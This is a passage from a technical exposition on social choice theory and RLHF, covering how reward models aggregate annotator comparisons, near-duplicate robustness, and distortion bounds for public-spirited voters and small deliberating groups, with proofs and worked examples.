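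But these axioms now apply to the collected labels, not to the population's preferences. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen annotator of the five to label each of the three pairs, drawing again for each pair. B always beats C, and it beats A 40% of the time, so B is the Condorcet winner of the labels 40% of the time. A, the population's Condorcet winner, beats both B and C only 36% of the time, so the fit ranks B first more often than A. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the fit gives all three answers the same score, although all five annotators prefer B to C. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto optimality can fail in this setting.

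If one randomly chosen annotator labels all three pairs, the fit reproduces that annotator's ranking, so A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%.

Another reason the theorem is a weak explanation of RLHF's success is that a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. When different annotators label similar prompts, the model can hardly reproduce each label separately, so it partly averages them. This again produces win shares between 0 and 1, and with them the Borda-like behaviour that the theorem excludes.

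### Replacing several labels by their majority

Xiao and colleagues also consider pairs with several labels. They replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice and fit the reward model to those choices. Each answer's total wins, now counted from majority votes, are again its Copeland score. If the developer has every annotator's complete ranking and the reward model can give each answer any score, this fit satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. With the five annotators, it returns the ranking A, B, C. Ge and colleagues show that when rewards must be linear in features, the same change guarantees pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality.

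A developer who samples annotators needs enough labels on each pair to identify the majority preference in the population. If the population splits 60–40, a random panel of five sides with the minority 32% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2%. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more labels.

A majority label also discards the size of the majority, so votes of three to two and five to none look the same. This matters for average utility because noisy win shares carry some information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, where 70% of people mildly prefer $a$ and 30% strongly prefer $b$, $a$ wins 51% of the comparisons although its average utility is only 0.14 and $b$'s is 0.30. A reward model fitted to the original labels scores the two almost equally. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reference model that splits evenly between them,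 the trained model gives each answer about half the time, and average utility is about 0.22. With majority labels, $a$ wins every comparison and the gap between the scores grows without limit. The trained model then always answers $a$, and average utility falls to 0.14.

Xiao and colleagues raise a different objection, about fairness to minorities. If three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, a model that always gives the majority's choice ignores the other two people. They suggest giving the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. The standard fit can do this when there are only two answers. The 60–40 split puts their scores 0.41 apart, and this gap produces those probabilities when $\lambda = 1$ and the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

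For larger sets of answers, they propose dividing annotators into groups with consistent preferences and giving each group a share of the output in proportion to its size. A simple approximation is to give each answer as often as people rank it first. Random Dictatorship uses the same lottery, so the approximation has the same weakness when people make small errors across a long list. With the five annotators, the approximation would give A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. The standard fit, under the same $\lambda$ and an even reference, gives C 11% of the time, although nobody ranks C first.

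### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often words the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions in a dataset is a poor guide to what people want. This number can change which answer wins the Borda count. Suppose the list for the five annotators contains four near-identical versions of A, and annotators choose between these versions at random. Each version wins 60% of its comparisons with B, 60% with C and 50% with each of the other three versions, for a Borda score of 2.7. B wins 40% against each version of A and 100% against C, for a score of 2.6. A now comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

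Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define robustness to near-duplicates using a distance between answers, such as the distance between numerical representations of their text. For any list of answers and any tolerance $\delta$, there must be a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding an answer within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing score by more than $\delta$. The two near-duplicates must also score within $\delta$ of each other. The data must match the population's win share on every pair, so that sampling error cannot account for changes in the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large scores, is not robust by this definition.

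Their solution is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. A comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, with answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth answer is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395, most of it taken from the answer at (1, 1), which drops to 0.025. The other two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted fit is robust if each annotator's utility changes gradually with distance.

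If the three answers that the five annotators ranked take up equal parts of the space, the four versions of A share a weight of one third, and B comes first again. The weighting makes the result stable but does not show whether A or B should win. In other cases it can improve average utility. In one of the bad cases for Borda, the worst answer, $c$, came first because the list contained a great many copies of a mediocre answer, $b$. If the copies shared the weight of a single answer, the best answer, $a$, would win, because it ties with $b$ and beats $c$.

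Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate answers changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely changed the average scores under the weighted fit. The researchers designed this example to demonstrate the standard fit's failure, and they note that it does not show how common such duplicates are in real data.

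The weighting also requires someone to choose a distance measure and the space of possible answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the problem of finding duplicates with the problem of deciding which answers count as close. Two medical answers that differ only in a decimal point may have almost the same representation but very different value to a patient, so utility would not change gradually with distance.

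Maximal lotteries handles exact copies well, but according to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies can change its result however close they are. Suppose A and B tie, and someone adds a near-copy of B that narrowly beats both. The near-copy is a Condorcet winner, so it gets all the probability.

### Majority principles or average utility

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher average utility. An answer's average utility does not change when someone adds a copy of it to the list. People who care about average utility therefore have reason to want both Pareto optimality and robustness to near-duplicates. They disagree with defenders of the axioms only about those that concern majorities.

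The best argument for majority principles is that developers can check them with ordinary comparisons, but cannot check average utility this way. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method of fitting rewards can misjudge average utility by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited comparisons and only two annotators and two answers. A majority vote also gives everyone equal influence, whatever they claim to have at stake. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a short summary of the work with Ge and others, Micha (2025) argues that differences rooted in values are legitimate, and that developers may need to reconsider the usual algorithm where they exist.

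The best argument for average utility is that a majority may hardly care which option wins. In the college-application chatbot example, Condorcet consistency requires leaving out the information about the Pell Grant, and would still require this if the poorer students' stakes were a thousand times higher. The axioms are also pass-or-fail tests, so they don't distinguish a rule that violates them rarely and with little loss of welfare from one that violates them often and with great loss.

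With anonymous, noisy comparisons, there is little need to choose between meeting the Condorcet criterion and limiting worst-case distortion. Maximal lotteries always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, and its worst-case distortion, $D(\beta)$, is the lowest possible when each person gives one comparison. Xiao et al. credit Maura-Rivero et al. (2025) and Liu et al. (2025) with showing that training methods built on this rule are Condorcet-consistent. Copeland has a weaker guarantee, with distortion of at most $D(\beta)^2$, though Flanigan et al. prove a separate bound for voters who give some weight to the common good.

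The majority axioms again conflict with maximizing average utility when developers can collect several comparisons from each person, because an answer can then be shown to have the highest average utility even though it loses every majority vote. Developers who can learn how strongly people feel therefore have good reason to give up the majority axioms. Giving them up has no worst-case benefit when developers have only a single anonymous comparison from each person.

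## Theorems for annotators who weigh the common good

The distortion theorems so far assume that people compare options only by their own benefit. Many voters also care about how a decision affects everyone else, which Flanigan and colleagues call public spirit. They prove that even a little public spirit bounds the distortion of some voting rules when utilities are unrestricted and voters submit only rankings.

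### Ranking by a mix of own and average utility

With $U(x)$ again standing for average utility, a person $i$ with public spirit $\gamma_i$, a number from 0 to 1, ranks options by

$$v_i(x) = (1-\gamma_i)\,u_i(x) + \gamma_i\,U(x).$$

An annotator with γ = 0 is the self-interested voter of the classical theory. At γ = 1, every annotator ranks the options by the population's average utility, so all the ballots are the same and list the best option first.

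In the fifty-fifty example, where $a$ averages 0.5 and $b$ averages 50, a supporter of $a$ with public spirit γ values $a$ at $1 - 0.5\gamma$ and $b$ at $50\gamma$, and so ranks $b$ first once γ exceeds about 0.02. Supporters of $b$ already rank it first, so a weight of just over 2% on everyone's welfare turns a tie into a unanimous vote for the better option.

The tie is harder to break when the difference in welfare is smaller. If the supporters of $b$ valued it at 2 instead of 100, the others would switch to $b$ only at γ above 2/3, but choosing $a$ would still give half the welfare of $b$. In general, if the supporters of $b$ value it at $H$, the tie holds only while $H \le 2/\gamma - 1$. That limit is 9 at γ = 0.2 and 3 at γ = 0.5. Rankings still don't show how strongly people feel, but a large enough difference in welfare now changes them.

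### How much better a losing option can be

The key lemma of Flanigan and colleagues extends this to any pair of options. Suppose that everyone has public spirit of at least γ, which is above zero, and that a share $p$ of people rank $a$ above $b$. Then

$$\frac{U(b)}{U(a)} \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{p} + 1.$$

To prove it, take any person $i$ who ranks $a$ above $b$. By the definition of $v_i$,

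$$(1-\gamma_i)\,u_i(a) + \gamma_i U(a) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma_i)\,u_i(b) + \gamma_i U(b) \;\ge\; \gamma_i U(b).$$

The second inequality drops the person's own utility for $b$, which is never negative. Dividing by $\gamma_i$ gives

$$\frac{1-\gamma_i}{\gamma_i}\,u_i(a) + U(a) \;\ge\; U(b).$$

The fraction gets smaller as $\gamma_i$ rises, so replacing $\gamma_i$ with the minimum γ cannot lower the left side. Next, add up these inequalities over everyone who ranks $a$ above $b$, and divide by the size $n$ of the whole population:

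$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a \succ_i b} u_i(a) \;+\; p\,U(a) \;\ge\; p\,U(b).$$

The sum leaves out the people who prefer $b$, so $1/n$ times the sum is at most $U(a)$. Replacing that quantity with $U(a)$ and dividing by $p\,U(a)$ completes the proof.

The idea is that someone who still prefers $a$, knowing that $b$ is much better for people in general, must gain a lot from $a$ personally. That gain counts toward the average utility of $a$, so the average can't be very low. For a tied vote the bound is $2/\gamma - 1$, which equals the ratio in the fifty–fifty example at the point where the tie breaks, so the lemma cannot be tightened for ties.

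### Which rules benefit

Write $z$ for $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 4 at γ = 0.2 and 1 at γ = 0.5. A Condorcet winner has the support of at least half the people against the best option, so its distortion is at most $2z+1$. As in the earlier proofs, at most two pairwise wins or ties lead from the Copeland winner to the best option. Each step loses at most a factor of $2z+1$, and Copeland's distortion is therefore at most

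$$\left(\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}+1\right)^2,$$

which is 81 at γ = 0.2 and 9 at γ = 0.5. From γ ≈ 0.62 upwards it is no higher than Copeland's bound of 5 in the metric setting, and it doesn't require people and options to be points in a space.

Flanigan and colleagues show that Copeland can really do this badly. The utilities below follow their construction for γ = 0.5.

| Share of people | Utility of o | Utility of k | Utility of w |
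|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/18 |

After adding public spirit, the first half of the population is indifferent between $k$ and $w$, and the second half between $o$ and $k$. Suppose they all break these ties in favour of the worse option. The votes between $w$ and $k$ and between $k$ and $o$ are then even, so a few extra people can make $w$ beat $k$ and $k$ beat $o$. If the list also contains a near-copy of $k$ that ties with $k$, then $w$ wins two pairwise votes and every other option wins only one. Copeland therefore picks $w$, which is worth a ninth of $o$, although nearly everyone ranks $o$ above $w$. Such a population is contrived, and the bound at γ = 0.5 is 3 whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

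Public spirit helps Borda and plurality much less, because either can choose an option that few people prefer to the best one. With 100 options, a person who ranks $w$ first and $o$ last gives $w$ a lead of 99 Borda points over $o$, which cancels the ballots of 99 people who rank $o$ just above $w$. So $w$ can win with only 1% of people preferring it to $o$, and the lemma with $p = 1/m$ gives a bound of $mz+1$. A plurality winner needs first place on at least $1/m$ of the ballots, which gives the same bound. The table also includes maximin, which picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest.

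| Rule | Worst-case distortion with $m$ options | 100 options, γ = 0.2 | 100 options, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | $(2z+1)^2$ | 81 | 9 |
| Plurality | $mz+1$ | 401 | 101 |
| Borda | between $(m-1)z+1$ and $mz+1$ | 397 to 401 | 100 to 101 |
| Maximin | between $(m-1)z+1$ and $mz+1$ | 397 to 401 | 100 to 101 |
| Veto | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

Veto picks the option that the fewest people rank last, and public spirit doesn't help it unless γ is 1. Take γ = 0.5, and suppose 99% of people value $o$ at 1 and two other options, $w$ and $c$, at 0. The remaining 1% value $w$ at 0.99, $c$ at 0.985 and $o$ at 0. The large group ranks $c$ last and the small group ranks $o$ last. Nobody ranks $w$ last, so it wins, even though the average utility of $o$ is 100 times as high. A smaller minority makes the ratio larger.

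Copeland's advantage is limited to long lists, since plurality has the lower worst case when there are fewer than $4/\gamma$ options (20 at γ = 0.2). Flanigan and colleagues prove that every rule that awards points by ballot position has a distortion of at least order $\sqrt{m}$, and they devise one whose distortion grows no faster than $m^{2/3}$. A fitted reward model ranks answers by Borda score, and a language model can produce any number of answers, so RLHF would lack a useful guarantee even if annotators were public-spirited and gave exact rankings.

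Flanigan and colleagues leave out randomised rules. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting*, by Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, gives a randomised rule for choosing one option with a distortion of at most $4/\gamma - 2$. At γ = 0.2 this bound is 18, compared with 81 for Copeland.

A direct calculation gives an even smaller upper bound on the distortion of maximal lotteries. The lemma implies that any option $x$ has average utility at least $\gamma\,p\,U(o)$, where $p$ is the share of people who rank $x$ above the best option $o$. An option drawn from a maximal lottery wins at least half the votes against $o$ on average, so the lottery's average utility is at least $\gamma\,U(o)/2$. Its distortion is therefore at most $2/\gamma$, which is 10 at γ = 0.2 and 4 at γ = 0.5.

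### When more public spirit makes the outcome worse

Under every voting rule, the worst-case outcome does not get worse as people become more public-spirited, provided that everyone has the same γ as it rises. The proof uses the fact that blending in the average twice is the same as blending it in once with a larger weight. The values that people rank by at γ = 0.5 are therefore also those of a population with γ = 0.2 whose own utilities were already partly blended. Both populations produce the same ballots and the same averages, so any welfare loss possible at 0.5 is also possible at 0.2.

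If public spirit rises by different amounts for different people, Flanigan and colleagues still prove that the worst case never gets worse under Copeland or plurality, or under any rule when there are at most three options. They leave the other cases open.

A particular population can nevertheless end up worse off. Suppose five annotators have these utilities.

| Annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
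|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.26 |

At γ = 0, three annotators rank A, C, B and two rank B, C, A. The Borda count gives A six points, C five and B four, so A wins, as it should. At γ = 0.5, the three move B ahead of C because B is better for people in general. The five rankings now match those in the opening example, where both the Borda count and a fitted reward model choose B. The three improved their rankings, yet the winner's average utility fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Above γ ≈ 0.6, the other two move A ahead of C, and A wins again.

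Flanigan and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, any rule that never picks an option everyone ranks below some other one will do worse in some population when public spirit rises, unless the rule is a dictatorship. A dictatorship always picks the first choice of one particular voter.

### Selfish voters and misjudged welfare

The bounds depend on the least public-spirited person, so a single voter with γ = 0 would seem to ruin them. For Copeland this isn't so. If a share $c$ of people is entirely selfish and everyone else has public spirit of at least γ, the bound becomes

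$$\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\,(1/2 - c)}+1\right)^2.$$

At γ = 0.5, the bound on Copeland's distortion rises from 9 with no selfish voters to about 12 when 10% are selfish, 25 when 25% are, and 121 when 40% are. The bound holds for any selfish share below one half, because at least half of all voters support each step of Copeland's chain, so some of those supporters must be public-spirited. The guarantee can fail at one half, because if all the supporters of $a$ in the fifty–fifty example are selfish, the ballots stay tied even if the other half are public-spirited.

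The guarantee fails with far fewer selfish voters under Borda and plurality. Under either rule, an option can win even if only $1/m$ of the voters prefer it to the best option, so the guarantee holds only when the share of selfish voters is below $1/m$, or below 1% with 100 options.

The other requirement is that people know the average utilities. Flanigan and colleagues doubt that voters could even put useful numbers on these quantities, so they also let everyone make errors. A person may overrate their own utility for an option by a factor of up to $\delta$, overrate its average utility by a factor of up to $\eta$, and apply a different level of public spirit to each option. Copeland's distortion is then at most

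$$\left(\frac{2\delta(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}+\frac{\eta}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

When γ = 0.5 and both errors are limited to a factor of 2, the formula gives 64. Only relative errors matter, so it also covers people who underrate an option compared with the others.

The bound rises smoothly with the size of the errors, which is reassuring when they are moderate. But people could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 2. Suppose the supporters of $a$ in the fifty–fifty example assume that the other side cares about as much as they do. They would then estimate the average utility of $b$ at 0.5 instead of 50, and no level of public spirit below 1 would change their vote. The ballots would still be tied, even though $b$ is worth 100 times as much as $a$.

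### Several projects within one budget

Bedaywi and colleagues apply the model to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public projects and the government funds a set it can afford. They assume a person's utility for a set is the sum of their utilities for the projects in it.

They compare four kinds of ballot. Ranking projects by value gives the best guarantees unless public spirit is very low, and it is also the simplest ballot to fill in. Ranking projects by value for money leaves every deterministic rule with unbounded distortion. On a knapsack ballot, each resident submits their favourite affordable set of projects. The best achievable distortion with these ballots grows exponentially with the number of projects, $m$, if utilities sum to 1 and rules are deterministic, but public spirit reduces the growth to at most $m^3$.

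Even complete public spirit doesn't solve the budgeting problem. Suppose one of 100 projects costs the whole budget, each of the other 99 costs 1/99 of it, and everyone agrees on a ranking with the expensive project first. The ballots are the same whether that project is worth more than the other 99 together or only slightly more than each of them. A deterministic rule has to fund it, because it might provide all the value, but funding the other 99 might have produced almost 99 times as much welfare. Bedaywi and colleagues prove a lower bound of $(m-1)/\gamma$ on this loss factor for all deterministic rules that use these rankings.

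Lotteries reduce the growth to $\log m$, but the constants are large. For 100 projects at γ = 0.5, the bound is 96. A city could guarantee 100 by ignoring the ballots and funding one project at random, so the result is useful mainly for longer lists or higher γ.

A language model under a KL limit poses a similar problem, because the best permitted model depends on more than the order of the answers. Even if every annotator ranked purely by the common good, their exact rankings would not contain enough information to identify that model.

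### Public spirit with noisy comparisons

Flanigan and colleagues assume that voters rank without error, while Gölz and colleagues assume that annotators choose noisily but consider only themselves. Neither paper combines noisy choice with concern for the common good, so the results below are original calculations, not published theorems. They assume that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with $v_i$ in place of $u_i$ and, at first, that everyone has the same γ.

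The bounds based on $D(\beta)$ still hold. Each $v_i(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 because it is a weighted average of numbers in that range. The population average of $v_i(x)$ is $(1-\gamma)U(x) + \gamma U(x) = U(x)$. The proofs use only these two properties of utilities, so they apply to $v_i$ without change.

At γ = 1, all annotators have the same utilities, equal to the averages, so they disagree only because of noise. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted scores recover the order of the average utilities and, up to a factor of β, the differences between them. RLHF would therefore choose the best permitted model even under a KL limit, which an exact ranking alone could not ensure.

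A moderate γ already helps with the population that no rule could tell apart from others at β = 10. Every comparison in that population was 50–50, although $a$ is by far the best answer. At γ = 0.2, the large group takes into account that $a$ is better on average, so its slight preference for the other answers falls from 0.01 to 0.0004, and it chooses $a$ 49.9% of the time instead of 47.5%. The small group that values only $a$, 4.76% of people, still almost always chooses it. In total, $a$ wins about 52.3% of its comparisons with each other answer, so the Borda count, a fitted reward model and maximal lotteries would all select it.

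Reducing the standard error to half of the 2.3-point lead takes about 1,900 comparisons of a pair. The lead also gets smaller as the stakes do. If the large group values the other answers at only 0.001, and the small group is proportionally smaller, $a$ leads by a quarter of a point, and reducing the standard error to half of that lead takes about 160,000 comparisons.

Public spirit does not remove the underlying problem either. At γ = 0.2, if the share of people who value $a$ is 2.46% rather than 4.76%, all comparisons are again 50–50, even though $a$ is worth 2.5 times as much as any other answer. With one comparison per person and a long list of answers, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. This bound was 5 for selfish annotators, and the same construction gives about 1.4 at γ = 0.5.

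The effect on RLHF varies from case to case. In the earlier example, Borda chose $c$, the worst of three answers, because nearly every comparison was against $b$. A γ of 0.2 is enough to correct that error. The best answer, $a$, now wins 51.5% of its comparisons with $b$, while $c$ wins only 47.7%.

But the same γ does not change the outcome in the example where a KL limit forced the model to choose between $a$ and $b$. Out of 10,000 comparisons with the popular answer $c$, the nearly worthless $b$ still wins 5.4 on average and $a$ only 1.9, so RLHF still prefers $b$. The tiny minority who value $b$ gain so much from it that they still choose it over $c$. These annotators used to choose at random between $a$ and $c$, which gave $a$ most of its wins, but now they usually choose $c$ because it is better for everyone else. RLHF ranks $a$ above $b$ only when γ exceeds about 0.58.

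Public spirit can do harm when some annotators have more of it than others. Suppose half the annotators value $b$ at 1 and $a$ at 0, and the other half value $a$ at 0.5 and $b$ at 0, so $b$ has twice the average utility of $a$. With β = 5 and no public spirit, $a$ wins 47% of the comparisons. If the supporters of $b$ become completely public-spirited while the others remain selfish, $a$ wins 57%. The supporters of $b$ still prefer it, but by 0.25, the difference in average utility, rather than by 1, so they choose it less consistently.

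This could not happen with exact rankings, because neither group would change its ballot. But when the strength of a preference affects the data, people who moderate their own claims lose influence to those who don't. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under their model's assumptions, an annotator whose noisy choices feed into ordinary RLHF always gains by dishonestly choosing as if their preferences were stronger than they are.

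### What annotators would have to know

Ranking answers is difficult under this model because annotators have to compare their own utilities with other people's. Other distortion theorems assume that everyone's utilities are on a common scale, but they don't require annotators to use that scale. A public-spirited annotator has to be able to judge when an answer worth 1 to them is worth 100 to someone else. In the college-application example, a student from a wealthy family would have to know how much a poorer student might gain from reading about the Pell Grant.

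Flanigan and colleagues suggest that people can learn such things through discussion. But if voters can find out which option is best for everyone, why can't the organiser find out too and choose it? They answer that imposing the best option could seem undemocratic, and that voters should decide for themselves how much weight the common good deserves. This answer is persuasive for elections but weaker for a company training a language model, because the company makes many choices for its users without a vote.

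Shared mistakes about the common good may be the most serious danger, because they don't cancel out when comparisons are pooled. Selfish annotators each report on their own interests, which they know well, and one person's errors tend to cancel another's. Suppose instead that everyone, including the poorer students, ranked purely by the common good but believed that hardly anybody needs the Pell Grant. Nobody's comparisons would then show that some students need it, and collecting more comparisons would only confirm the error. The robustness theorem gives no protection against this, because its bound increases without limit as the misjudgement grows.

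People may also have different ideas of what the common good is. Flanigan and colleagues note that some would judge an option by whoever benefits least from it instead of by the average benefit. In the fifty–fifty example, each option gives somebody a utility of 0, so voters who weighed the worst-off person would see no difference between the two, and the tie would remain.

The proof also fails if the annotators are not among the people affected. Its last step counts an annotator's own gain from $a$ as part of the average utility of $a$, which is wrong if the average covers only users. Suppose annotators personally value $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, while users value $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 0.9. At γ = 0.2, the annotators value $a$ at 0.8 and $b$ at 0.18 overall, so they all choose $a$, which is worthless to users. But if the annotators had no preference of their own, any γ above zero would make them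 rank purely by what is good for users. A handful of outsiders could then represent a large population well, as long as they understood it.

A developer could instead leave annotators to report their own preferences and take account of the common good when training the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a version of this, in which γ is a constraint on the trained model. Among the models that satisfy the constraint, training looks for the one with the highest average utility. Compared with some reference model, a person may lose out only if

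$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{personal loss} \;\le\; \gamma \times \text{average gain}.$$

At γ = 0.2, a loss of 1 to one person is allowed only if the average gain is at least 4. At γ = 0, nobody may be worse off than under the reference model. Annotators no longer have to guess other people's utilities.

The developer has to estimate them instead, which requires many comparisons from each identified person. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's choices, so someone who chooses consistently appears to have more at stake than someone who clicks carelessly. They acknowledge that such settings concentrate power in whoever chooses them, but point out that ordinary RLHF already weights people implicitly through who gets into the annotator pool.

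## Theorems for annotators who deliberate in small groups

A public-spirited annotator has to judge how much everyone else has at stake. In a group of three, an annotator can ask the only two other people. Goel and colleagues study such small groups in the metric setting, where a person's dissatisfaction with an option is their distance from it. They prove that discussions among three or four people can beat the best guarantees any rule could offer if everyone voted alone.

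### What a group reports

The organiser draws a few people at random, gives them two options and asks which is better for the group as a whole. The group reports the option with the smaller total distance from its members. Many groups do this for each pair of options, and the Copeland rule then counts majorities of groups instead of majorities of voters. How strongly each member feels affects the group's decision, but the organiser learns only which option the group chose.

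For example, suppose $a$ is at 0 and $b$ is at 1 on a line, with 60% of people just on $a$'s side of the midpoint and 40% at $b$. A plain majority vote picks $a$, although its average distance from people is 0.7, about 2.3 times the average distance of 0.3 for $b$.

In a group of three, someone near the midpoint loses almost nothing if the group picks $b$, but someone at $b$ loses 1 if it picks $a$, so one person at $b$ outweighs two near the midpoint. A group reports $a$ only if all three members are near the midpoint, which happens 21.6% of the time ($0.6^3$), so $b$ wins.

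Real discussions don't always end with the best option for the group, so Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the outcome is random. A person's strength of preference is how much closer they are to one option than the other, divided by the distance between the options. If the supporters of $a$ have total strength $A$ and those of $b$ have total strength $B$, the group reports $a$ with probability $A/(A+B)$. This would happen if people spoke up in proportion to how strongly they felt and the group adopted the view of a random speaker.

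### Bounds for groups of two, three and four

The table gives upper bounds on Copeland's distortion.

| Group size | Group always picks the option with the smaller total distance | Group picks in proportion to strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.41 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 4 | no specific bound | 1.91 |
| Large $k$ | 1 plus order $1/k$ | 1 plus order $\sqrt{(\log k)/k}$ |

When people vote alone, Copeland's rule has a distortion of 5, no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3, and no randomized rule can guarantee less than about 2.11. Deliberation in groups of three brings the distortion below 3 if each group always picks its best option, but deliberation in groups of two does not, at least under Copeland's rule.

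Goel and colleagues compare the randomized version with lotteries over individual rankings. Their guarantee of 2.31 for groups of three was better than that of any lottery known when they first published it, but Cai and colleagues have since proved a better one, 2.1248, for a lottery. For groups of four, the guarantee is 1.91, which no lottery over individual rankings can match.

### Why discussion lowers the bound

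Put $a$ and $b$ a distance of 1 apart, and let $t_i = d(i,a) - d(i,b)$ be the amount by which person $i$ is closer to $b$. By the triangle inequality, $t_i$ lies between −1 and 1. Let $\mu$ be its average over everyone, and suppose it is positive, so that $b$ is the better option. The average cost of $a$ is then $\mu$ more than that of $b$. Each person's distances to the two options add up to at least 1, so person $i$ is at least $(1-t_i)/2$ away from $b$, and the average cost of $b$ is at least $(1-\mu)/2$. Together these give

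$$\frac{\text{average cost of } a}{\text{average cost of } b} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{2\mu}{1-\mu} \;=\; \frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

We still need to find how large $\mu$ can be if at least half of all groups report $a$. A group reports $a$ when its members' values of $t_i$ add up to less than zero, with ties going either way. This is now a problem in probability that no longer involves the geometry. We want the largest mean that a distribution on $[-1, 1]$ can have if the sum of $k$ independent draws from it is at most zero at least half the time.

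For one person the answer is 1/2, which gives the familiar ratio of 3. For groups of three it is 1/4, which lowers the ratio to 5/3. Goel and colleagues obtained the 1/4 with numerical optimisation software. As in the earlier proofs, this factor of 5/3 can apply twice under Copeland, so Copeland's distortion is at most $(5/3)^2$, or about 2.78.

The worst case for groups of three has half the people at 0.25 and half at $b$. Two people at 0.25 exactly balance one at $b$, so if the people at 0.25 are slightly closer to $a$, the side with two members decides, and the groups split evenly between $a$ and $b$. The average distance is 0.625 to $a$ and 0.375 to $b$, a ratio of 5/3. The mirror image of this population produces the same reports, so no deterministic rule that relies on groups of three can guarantee a lower ratio.

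Pairs have a different weakness. Suppose 71% of people stand at $b$, or very slightly towards the middle, and 29% stand at $a$. Every mixed pair narrowly prefers $a$ and reports it, and only half of all pairs consist of two supporters of $b$. The reports are therefore tied, although people are on average 2.4 times as far from $a$ as from $b$, and an ordinary majority vote would have chosen $b$ easily. If groups choose partly by chance, a mixed pair reports each option about half the time and $b$ wins 71% of the reports, which helps to explain why pairs have a better bound in the version with chance.

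In large groups, the average of the members' $t_i$ is nearly normally distributed, so its mean and median almost coincide. If half the groups report $a$, the median is at most zero, so the mean cannot be far above zero. The gap between mean and median shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, however many options there are. Examples like the one with people at 0.25 show that for odd $k$ no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below $1 + 2/k$. Goel and colleagues conjecture that such examples are the worst possible. If so, Copeland's distortion would be at most $(1+2/k)^2$, or 1.96 for groups of five.

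### Rules that gain nothing from small groups

Asking each group for its favourite option on the whole list and then applying Plurality Veto can be useless, even though Plurality Veto has a better guarantee than Copeland when people vote alone. Goel and colleagues describe a case where everyone is slightly more than 1 away from an option $c$. For every possible group of three, the list also contains an option at distance 1 from the group's members and 3 from everybody else.

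All three members of each group like the option made for them best, so they report it without discussion, and no group reports $c$. In a large population, whichever reported option wins is on average nearly three times as far from the annotators as $c$. Plurality Veto and Random Dictatorship always choose some group's favourite, so their distortion remains 3 for groups of any fixed size. Copeland avoids this because it compares two options at a time. When $c$ is compared with another option, a random group almost never includes any of the three people that option was made for, so it prefers $c$, and $c$ wins every comparison. This case is less artificial than it looks, because a language model's list of possible answers could well contain an answer tailored to each small group.

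Larger groups can also reduce distortion. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) show in *Can a Few Decide for Many?* that one random panel achieves almost optimal distortion if its size grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Goel and colleagues doubt that a large panel would find its best option in practice. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which conformity appeared in groups of around five, and research suggesting that people are less candid in groups of more than eight.

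### Other models of discussion

*Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (Goel and Lee, 2016) presents an earlier model that casts doubt on pairs for another reason. In this model, people's opinions are points on a graph, and a sequence of small groups passes votes to representatives until one person has them all. Goel and Lee prove that no sequence of two-person discussions satisfying some natural axioms can get arbitrarily close to the best opinion, even when everyone is honest and opinions lie on a line. If two people have equal say, an extreme partner can pull the decision a long way, but in a group of three, the other two can outvote the extremist. Groups of three get arbitrarily close to the best opinion as the population grows, provided that the graph is a line, tree, grid or other "median graph", in which any three points have a unique point between them.

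Pairs can still do well if each pair starts from the previous pair's result. In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) give two random people the current proposal and let them replace it with anything they both like at least as much. On median graphs, the expected distortion approaches 1.208 and falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which involve at most 20 people. In general metric spaces, it is at most 3.

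These pairs can propose new options. In the 60–40 example, a compromise at the midpoint was not on the ballot, but it would be 0.2 away from people on average, compared with 0.3 for $b$. Similarly, annotators could write a better answer instead of choosing between two poor ones.

Fain and colleagues assume that each pair maximises the product of its members' gains over the current proposal. If one person's utilities were all ten times larger, every product would be ten times larger and the pair would make the same choice. So nobody has to compare one person's gain with another's, but a person with more at stake also gets no extra influence.

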